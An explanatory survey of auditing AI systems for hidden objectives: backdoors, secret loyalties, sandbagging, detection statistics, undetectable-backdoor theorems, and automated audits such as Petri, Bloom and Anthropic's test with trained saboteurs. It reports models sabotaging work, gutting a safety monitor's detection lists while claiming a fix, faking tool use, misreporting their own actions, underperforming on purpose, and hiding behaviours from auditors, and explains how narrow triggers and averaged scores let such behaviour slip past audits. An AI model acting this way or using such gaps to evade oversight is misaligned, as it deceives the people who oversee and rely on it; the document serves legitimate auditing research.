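# What outside audits, red-teaming and disclosure rules can detect of hidden objectives in AI systems

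## Hidden objectives, outside auditors and levels of access

A hidden objective is an aim that shapes an AI system's behaviour but has not been disclosed to the people who use or oversee it. The concern is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training process alters the weights until the model's output scores well, so nobody writes out the model's behaviour as rules. Any aim the finished model has lies somewhere in those weights, where nobody can look it up as a programmer looks up a line of code. A developer can therefore release a model without knowing everything it is disposed to do, and customers know even less.

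An external auditor is a person or organization outside the developer that examines a model or the developer's practices and reports on them. Some auditors only question the model, while others study its weights, its training data or the developer's records. Much of the work is red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults.

### What sets a hidden objective apart

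Suppose a coding assistant writes a program with a security hole. The cause may be a bug, such as a fault in the surrounding software that cuts off long answers. The assistant may lack the ability to write secure code. It may have a visible bias, such as favoring one outdated library, which any regular customer would notice. Or it may write secure code for nearly everyone but leave holes in code for one government's contractors. Only the last case involves a hidden objective, but the faulty program can look the same in all four.

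*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that distinguish a wrong aim from a lack of ability. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens the actions that lead to reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its ability in the new levels but had learned an aim something like "move right".

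Nobody watching the training levels could have known this. Langosco's group treats the inference as a case of Bayes' rule. If R is a candidate objective and τ is a record of what the agent did, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

In words, the probability of an objective after watching the agent is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the record. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "move right" predict the same runs, so P(τ | R) is the same for both, and even a thousand more runs would not help the observer tell them apart. A single level with the coin elsewhere does help, because the two objectives predict different runs there. However, "move towards the wall" also fitted the new runs, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "move right". An auditor of a language model has the same problem and also does not know which feature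 of the test to change.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on what drives AI behaviour, describes several motives that would make a language model behave the same way in training. The model might seek reward for its own sake, seek it to gain influence that it can later use for some other end, or have a collection of habits that happen to score well. Models with any of these motives would cheat on a task whenever cheating raised their score, and they would behave differently from one another only after release.

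It is also unclear whether "aim" is the right word. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. They apply the scale to a model that other researchers had trained, in a deliberately biased setting, to summarise loan applications. The model came to describe applicants of some nationalities in harsher words, and a monitor missed it. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acted by reflex. Telling which requires varying what the model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) leaves the same question open, because signals supplied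 from outside the model could fully explain the deception in its tests, and none of the tests established that the deceptive objective was the model's own.

An audit can go ahead without settling whether a model is planning or only reacting to a cue. The definition above requires only that an undisclosed aim shapes behaviour, and an applicant unfairly denied a loan is harmed in either case. But the difference matters for predicting what the model will do, because a reflex stays tied to its cue, while a model that plans can change tactics when it meets a new kind of test.

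### Planted and unintended objectives

Some hidden objectives are planted in a model deliberately. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes three kinds, which an attacker would most likely introduce by corrupting the training data. Systematic bias is a slant that shows across many topics, such as favour towards the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind, because an evaluator can uncover it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Their example is a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage the target. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective of advancing the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the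 principal. In the form that worries them most, the model needs no trigger and works towards the principal's goals across a wide range of situations.

They put sabotage, which makes a model slower or less capable, in a separate category. Ordinary performance tests tend to show the damage. They also note that the same method of attack may produce either a backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. If so, an attack that gives one model a crude bias could give a more capable successor a loyalty that is much harder to detect.

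Secret loyalties have attracted attention mainly because they could help someone seeking power, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists them among its risk factors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes them from overt loyalties, such as an instruction in a developer's published rules to favour the developer. The public, the market and governments can see an overt loyalty and object to it. The paper describes secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from loyalties activated by a single preset trigger to those where the model continually judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action breadth runs from one fixed action to whatever the model thinks will serve the principal.

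A model that inserts one specific flaw when it sees one specific password is narrow in both activation and action, and is hardly different from an ordinary backdoor. If only the action is broad, the password makes the model use its full judgement on the principal's behalf. If only the activation is broad, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation but always acts on them in the same way, such as by recommending one company's product. If both are broad, the model chooses when and how to act. Narrow activation makes detection harder because an auditor's random questions will almost never hit the trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have already built models of this narrow sort to test detection. Broad activation gives an auditor more chances to catch the model acting, though a model that chooses when to act may pass up most of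 its opportunities.

Other objectives arise in training without anyone intending them, as "move right" did. In one well-known result, researchers trained models on insecure code, and the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans in conversations unrelated to programming. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* points out that an objective's origin is separate from its aim. An extremist might plant an ideology rather than loyalty to a principal, and a loyalty could appear by accident if serving the head of the company happened to earn high scores in training. The essay suggests that something like this may have happened when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering.

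The origin of a hidden objective matters to an auditor because someone who plants one has to tamper with the model or its training, which may leave traces in logs, data and records of changes. There is also a limited number of people to whom an attacker is likely to make a model loyal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are roughly 25 high-priority principals, plus another 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is counted, and concludes that planted loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than unintended aims. "Strictly" seems too strong, because an attacker, unlike a training process, can study the auditor's methods and keep revising the model until it passes. The short list of names helps most against an attacker who has not prepared the model for questions about them.

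### Three levels of access

The usual terms for auditors' levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper takes "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing, with "grey-box" levels between them, and adds "outside-the-box" for knowledge of how a model was developed and how people use it. In this section, activations are the intermediate values that a network computes while it processes an input. Gradients measure how the output would change if the input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.

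| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test questions; search for bad behaviour by trial and error |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to change the model | Compute attacks from gradients; study internal workings; fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, logs, staff and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to its source; spot shortcuts in development; aim tests at what the developer left out |

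At the start of 2024, every publicly known external audit of a leading model had been essentially black-box. Casper and colleagues, writing at the time, thought this inadequate for several reasons. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses miss backdoors. Auditors also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a filter may be hiding the model's faults. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve these problems, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

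A finite set of questions can reveal a fault if one of them triggers it, but it cannot show that the fault is absent without further assumptions. Studying the model's internals can at least provide evidence of absence. Casper's group gives the example of an auditor who suspects a model of flattering users' political views. Black-box access only lets the auditor collect answers and look for flattery, while white-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's activations carry any information about the user's politics. If they carry none, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. That would be stronger evidence than any number of neutral answers.

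Developers object to giving auditors deeper access. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They are more concerned that auditors will leak weights or trade secrets, and they propose three remedies: an interface that lets auditors run any analysis without being able to copy the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. The secure rooms are similar to the idea of embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

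The argument rests on a survey of other people's research, which includes no experiment where two teams with different access searched for the same hidden objective. The evidence that white-box attacks are stronger is clearest for image recognition. Casper's group concedes that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that nobody yet knew how to scale thorough interpretation of a model's internals to large models. The claim that black-box access cannot rule out faults is better supported, because it follows from the size of the input space. The recommendation that auditors always state what access they had is also well supported, since "we found nothing" means little without that information. Casper's group adds that a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust in the model.

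### Practising on known faults

Auditors' methods need to be tested at every level of access. Released models are poor material for this because when a method finds nothing, the model may have no fault or the method may have missed it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a research proposal from the AI company Anthropic, recommended deliberately training models to have known faults so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Such models are called model organisms, by analogy with the laboratory animals of biology. The proposal ranks them by realism. The least realistic misbehave because their makers explicitly trained or told them to, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. The most realistic develop the fault even though their makers designed the training to prevent it.

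Most of the practical work is nearer the bottom, and Smith and colleagues see a problem with it. A model trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase may be showing a conditioned response, and a detector that catches this might miss a model that deceives by calculation. A high score on model organisms is therefore good evidence that a detector can find faults of the same kind, but weaker evidence that it can find others.

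Researchers often use model organisms in auditing games, in which investigators try to find what was planted in a model without being told what it is. The idea goes back to a team under Chris Olah at OpenAI. One researcher would tamper with an image classifier, for instance to make it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to work out the change from the network's internals. *Automating Auditing* (Hubinger, 2021) sets out rules for playing the game with language models. A judge writes a specification of how the model should behave. An attacker then modifies a model, trying to make it violate the specification as badly as possible without the auditor discovering how. The auditor can inspect the modified model's internals, but does not get the training data or the original model, and has to describe what is wrong. The judge scores that description. In one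 of Hubinger's imagined rounds, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of politics, and the auditor reports only that it talks about politics too much. The auditor gets a medium-low score for noticing a symptom but not the political slant.

An audit can miss a hidden objective (a false negative) or raise an alarm about a model that has none (a false positive). Auditing games in which every model has something planted in it can measure only false negatives, so a fair test also needs clean models. When hidden objectives are rare, false positives can easily outnumber real finds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a method catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the clean models. It will flag about 59 models, of which about 50 are clean.

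*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested models that researchers had trained to sandbag, or perform below their real ability on a test. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently elicited, or brought out, the models' full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers still recommended the training to remove possible sandbagging, which it can do even if no one has established that a model is sandbagging.

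A fault can be detected without being removed, or removed without being detected. Banerjee and Aarne regard political bias, by contrast, as easy to detect and hard to remove, because developers cannot readily trace it to particular examples among trillions of words of training text, and later training may suppress the obvious signs but leave subtler ones. Black-box findings are especially hard to act on because the developer can do little with them except train the model on the examples that went wrong. According to Casper and colleagues, that can leave the cause in place.

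## What a limited number of tests can and cannot rule out

An audit that finds nothing is still some evidence against frequent behaviours, because they would probably have appeared in the tests. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tests the auditor ran and how the auditor chose them.

### The detection formula and the rule of three

Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability p in each conversation, and an auditor runs n independent tests that resemble real conversations. One test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

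P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears in 1 conversation in 10,000, an auditor who runs 2,100 tests, about the number of transcripts in one published audit, has about a 19% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^2100). For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests.

Auditors usually find no instance of the behaviour and want to know how common it could still be. The usual method is to find the rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. That chance is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 2,100 clean tests, the bound is about 1 in 700.

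Even a rare behaviour can occur many times when a model is widely used. Over 100 million real conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 10,000 times. A rate of 1 in 700, which the clean audit only just excludes, would mean about 143,000 cases.

Developers often report a clean result as a failure rate of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 runs each, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically failed, so the test could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

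The rule of three also assumes that one case is enough for the auditor to notice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, published by OpenAI in June 2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic. It assumed, more cautiously, that the audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. It also allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and kept the total risk of missing any of them at 5%. The lowest rate it could rule out was then about 0.003%, nearly seven times the figure the rule of three gives for the same sample. A behaviour just under that threshold could still appear almost 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

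### Chosen questions and secret triggers

The formula overstates an audit's chance of detection. It treats every test as independent, but 2,100 variations on twenty scenarios may reveal little more than the original twenty. It also assumes that the auditor recognizes the behaviour whenever it appears. Slightly slanted advice is easy to miss, and an auditor who recognizes only one instance in five effectively divides p by five, which lowers the chance of detection in the example above from 19% to about 4%.

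But the formula also underestimates what auditors can detect, because they seldom ask questions at random. An auditor who suspects that a model favours a certain company will ask about that company. If the favouritism shows in 1 such question in 10, thirty questions will expose it 96% of the time, even if it appears in only 1 ordinary conversation in 10,000. If those questions reveal nothing, however, the auditor can put an upper limit on the rate of favouritism only for questions of that kind, not for ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

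Neither approach helps much against an exact secret trigger. Suppose a backdoor responds only to one five-word phrase, whose words the attacker drew at random from a list of 10,000. There are 10^20 such phrases, so a billion different guesses would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of including the right one. The rule of three still gives a correct bound on how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, below 1 in 700, because ordinary users will almost never type the phrase. But that bound doesn't limit the risk from the attacker, who can type the phrase at will and trigger the behaviour every time.

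### What an alarm or a clean result means

Suppose next that 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective, and that a test catches 80% of those models but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Most of the alarms will be false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 models, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged model has a hidden objective:

P(hidden | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 14%

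For a model that the test clears, the probability is

P(hidden | cleared) = (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

The flag has raised the probability fourteenfold, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation. A second flag, from a test with the same error rates, would raise it to about 72% if the two tests made their mistakes independently, but tests built on the same idea probably don't.

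The answer depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Share of models with a hidden objective | If flagged | If cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Nobody knows which row applies to real models. There are too few leading models to estimate the figure from data, so choosing a row means judging how likely tampering or a training accident is, and reasonable people will choose different rows. The 80% detection rate can come only from model organisms, and an attacker who knows the test can work to lower it. An auditor can estimate the 5% false-positive rate by running the test on ordinary released models and counting the alarms, but only if those models are clean, which is what the test is meant to determine.

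### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Nobody can run 100 million tests before a release, so several groups have tried to predict rare behaviour from smaller sets of tests. Most use the fact that a language model's output is partly random, so a question that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another model graded the answers, and with so many answers per request, even rare grading mistakes would inflate that figure. However, for 82% of the requests, the same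 grader found no harmful answers among the 10,000 from Olmo-3-7B, so grading mistakes probably do not explain most of the result.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turn this randomness into a forecast. For each test question they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the question draws out the behaviour, which can be well above zero even if the behaviour never appeared in testing. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

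log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst question will be among many more. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, their estimates for requests about dangerous substances came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options, though only in multiple-choice questions.

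Jones and colleagues never forecast to a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test set, and they drew both sets from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how such a forecast can still fail. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts probably contains no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast is too low. This happened when Schwarzer and Niekum tried eleven models on real prompts that the makers of a public chat collection had marked as toxic. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven.

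They also point out that no forecaster can succeed if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, as is the case with a well-made backdoor. They propose fine-tuning the model until its failures follow the forecast line more closely. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. The method could help a developer who wants predictable failures, but it does little for an outsider who suspects the developer.

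Other methods can estimate the rate of one specified failure with fewer samples than plain repetition. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to push it towards harmful answers, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse and exaggerate the change that safety training made to a model, measure the failure rate where failure has become common, and extrapolate back to the original model. With about 1,000 graded runs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct measurements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of the sampling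 to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

All three methods need more than black-box access. They also require someone to specify the failure beforehand, which an auditor looking for a hidden objective often cannot do. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. The center presents this as a research problem, and auditors cannot yet use such estimates.

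To forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had the model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the method usually predicted the direction of change correctly for kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Over all 20 kinds, though, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web search tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error that Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also concede that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably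 not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the detection formula, the chance that it appears is about 10%.

Outside auditors do not have the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Almost all the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in the old conversations. So an outsider can use public chats to roughly estimate the rates of common failures in ordinary chat, but not of misbehaviour that depends on a secret phrase.

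### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases an auditor has no efficient way to find a backdoor, even by analysing the model instead of relying on lucky guesses. An efficient method is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The classifier works well, but the company keeps a secret key that shows it how to reverse any decision by altering the application very slightly.

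The result covers every classifier when the auditor has only black-box access. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes only standard cryptography, roughly that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. When the auditor has the weights and the training data, the result covers two simple families of model, one of them networks with a single hidden layer. The proof for this case assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

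Large language models have many layers, so the white-box results do not cover them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet certain design conditions. The result holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The paper also describes an extension by other researchers that applies to some language models but is far from practical. It identifies a weakness in one of the earlier work's white-box cases, where someone without the key can produce misleading inputs more effectively than the key holder can.

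The theorems show that no test can be guaranteed to detect every backdoor. They do not show that most backdoors are this well hidden, and practical detectors catch many cruder ones. The theorems also cover only backdoors that let a key holder change individual decisions, not a broad secret loyalty.

One response to the impossibility result is to remove the backdoor without trying to detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers are correct together about 61% of the time,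 so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the majority answer, without learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

The method works on a model only if the correct answers follow a pattern simple enough to allow this kind of rerouting. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works for several such patterns, including answers close to a linear or polynomial formula. The method requires no assumptions about the model itself and only black-box access to it. Nobody has such a formula for the right answer to an open-ended request, so the proofs do not apply to chatbots. Even where the method works, the auditor still cannot tell whether there was a backdoor or who planted it.

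*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, in which a defender examines one input at a time while the model is running and must say whether that input is the trigger. The defender can use other examples to work out what the answer should be and raise an alarm if the model's answer differs. With unlimited computing power, the defender succeeds whenever the attacker has changed few enough of the model's answers. With realistic computing power, the defender succeeds for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, but fails for general programs of moderate size under certain cryptographic assumptions. The proofs also require the trigger to be chosen at random. Real attackers can choose the trigger themselves, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge would make a backdoor too easy to hide.

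Banerjee and Aarne thought that an attacker would most likely corrupt the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot give the rule for recognizing triggers cryptographic strength if the rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Because the training run learned the rule from those examples, a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover it. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The proof does not apply to an insider who tampers with the weights or with the randomness in training. It also covers only how to reconstruct a trigger rule, which requires examples of inputs that set the backdoor off, and an auditor who does not yet know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples.

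## Audits that question the model and simulate its work

An auditor who does not know what triggers a hidden objective can still test the model in situations where one might appear. Building these situations by hand is slow because someone has to write every fake email and file, so researchers now use other language models for most of this work. An auditing model simulates the users and software around the model under test (the target), and a judge model scores the transcripts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of three ways the company checks its models, alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

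### How an audit runs

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is free software that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit starts with a list of concerns, which in Anthropic's pilot included deceiving users, flattering them, resisting shutdown and seeking power. Researchers then write seed instructions, which describe in plain English a situation to create and a behaviour to look for. In one group of seeds, the model being audited was an autonomous agent in a fictional organization and had a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files, and the audit tested whether the model would report it without being asked.

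Good seeds take several drafts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends trying early drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models misbehave more readily, which helps show whether a seed can draw out the behaviour at all. If a seed is vague, the auditing model fills the gaps with unlikely details, so many of the revisions add names, places and background.

The auditing model reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and invents tools, such as a command for reading files. Then it sends the first message as the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditing model makes up the result, so the target may "delete" a database that doesn't exist. If one approach fails, the auditing model can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. It can also prefill a reply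 by writing the target's first few words and letting the target continue.

Rollbacks make it harder to say how often a target misbehaved. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that the UK government's AI Security Institute built on Petri. The paper counts results on the last branch of a conversation, on any branch, and as an average over all branches. If a target misbehaves on only one of five branches, and that branch is not the last, the three counts are 0%, 100% and 20%.

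After the conversations, the judge model scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the worst ones. The pilot covered 14 models with 111 seeds. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds on each target with two auditing models and had three judges score every transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. People reading the transcripts found a pattern in which Grok 4 took steps nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the user asked.

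The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because a target's average depends on how many of the seeds could draw out the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. For the same reason, when no transcript shows the behaviour, auditors cannot use the rule of three to set an upper limit on how often it occurs in ordinary use. In later work on training models to behave better, Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

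Petri 2.0 also added a model that checks each of the auditing model's moves and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The resulting scenarios were more realistic, but they introduced temptations later and surrounded them with mundane material, and some targets missed them altogether. A lower score can therefore mean that the target missed the temptation.

When Petri reached its third version, Anthropic handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. The pilot had ranked Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The new version has an add-on called Dish, which Meridian Labs says runs the target inside its real production software, with its real system prompt and tools, while the auditing model acts only as a human user would. *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds, which developers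 can also read and prepare for.

### Measuring a behaviour once someone has named it

Petri explores widely, and its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), helps an auditor measure how common a particular odd behaviour is. One model analyses a description of the behaviour, another writes scenarios that might elicit it, a third runs them with the target, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of runs that score 7 or more.

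Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models that they had instructed to behave in unusual ways, and compared each with the same model without the instructions. With fifty runs per model, Bloom could tell the two apart in nine cases. In the tenth, the instructed behaviour was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. Bloom had a description of each behaviour from the start, so this is evidence that it can measure a known behaviour, but the test did not examine whether it can discover an unknown one.

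The result also depends on which model does the questioning. One planted quirk made the model grow peppier as the conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, the altered model scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. An audit that used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the quirk.

### Anthropic's test with open saboteurs

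In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model that was working against the company. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic. These models deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when the work was Anthropic's own. They were overt saboteurs, meaning that their training did not teach them to hide the sabotage or evade audits. Two more versions were benign comparisons. One had knowledge of the company's internal affairs, and the other had that knowledge but was also trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave.

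The researchers ran Petri on all five models with the settings of a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models, although one of the benign models had given a plainly false report while acting as a monitor.

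Some of the evidence was blatant. In one transcript, an engineer asked a saboteur model to repair a program that checked AI outputs for signs of danger and was crashing because it had run out of memory. The model emptied the lists of patterns that the program used to spot deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed. In another transcript, an employee demanded that the model release an AI system without authorization. It refused, as a well-behaved model would, and a judge who saw only the reply would have found nothing wrong. In its private reasoning, however, the model mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might win it more freedom for sabotage later.

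Without Bowman, the automated agent found only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained for the most flagrant sabotage. The judge had correctly scored almost all the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a written summary.

Suppose, for example, that a judge scores 1,000 transcripts from one model on a scale of 1 to 10, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean will typically be off by about 1.5/√1000, or 0.05, by chance. If five transcripts contain flagrant sabotage and score 9 instead of 2, the mean rises by 5 × 7/1000 = 0.035, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But someone who reads the twenty highest-scoring transcripts will probably find all five. Bowman worked in much this way and found many of his examples among transcripts that scored high for bizarre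 behaviour.

The benign models were also erratic, more so than the Claude models Anthropic had released, which made the averages harder to interpret. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their averages alone. The automated agent therefore failed partly because of the experiment's design, but an auditor of a new model cannot count on having a comparison model as well-behaved as Sonnet 4.5.

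Three catches out of three is also a small sample, since a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about 1 time in 20. Bowman also knew to look for sabotage, whereas an auditor of a real model does not know what kind of fault to look for, or whether there is one.

Treutlein and colleagues say that concealed sabotage would be much harder to find. A careful saboteur could do slightly worse work that looks like honest error. Honest models also make errors, and a grader looking for subtle flaws flagged even the benign models. Catching such a saboteur might require comparing average performance over many tasks, which Anthropic's auditing agents did not do effectively. The models in the experiment also revealed their aims in private reasoning and in response to prefills, possibly because of how the researchers had trained them. A saboteur that recognised the audit as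 a test could behave well until it was over. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours that they do not confess to when asked, and production auditing systems largely fail on the hardened ones. Anthropic's experiment is best treated as a minimum standard for any audit.

### What an outsider with an API lacks

The experiment was an internal audit. Outside auditors usually have only black-box access through an API, the interface that customers' programs use. An API might not allow prefills or show the private reasoning that exposed one saboteur. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which has better access than most outsiders, could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5.

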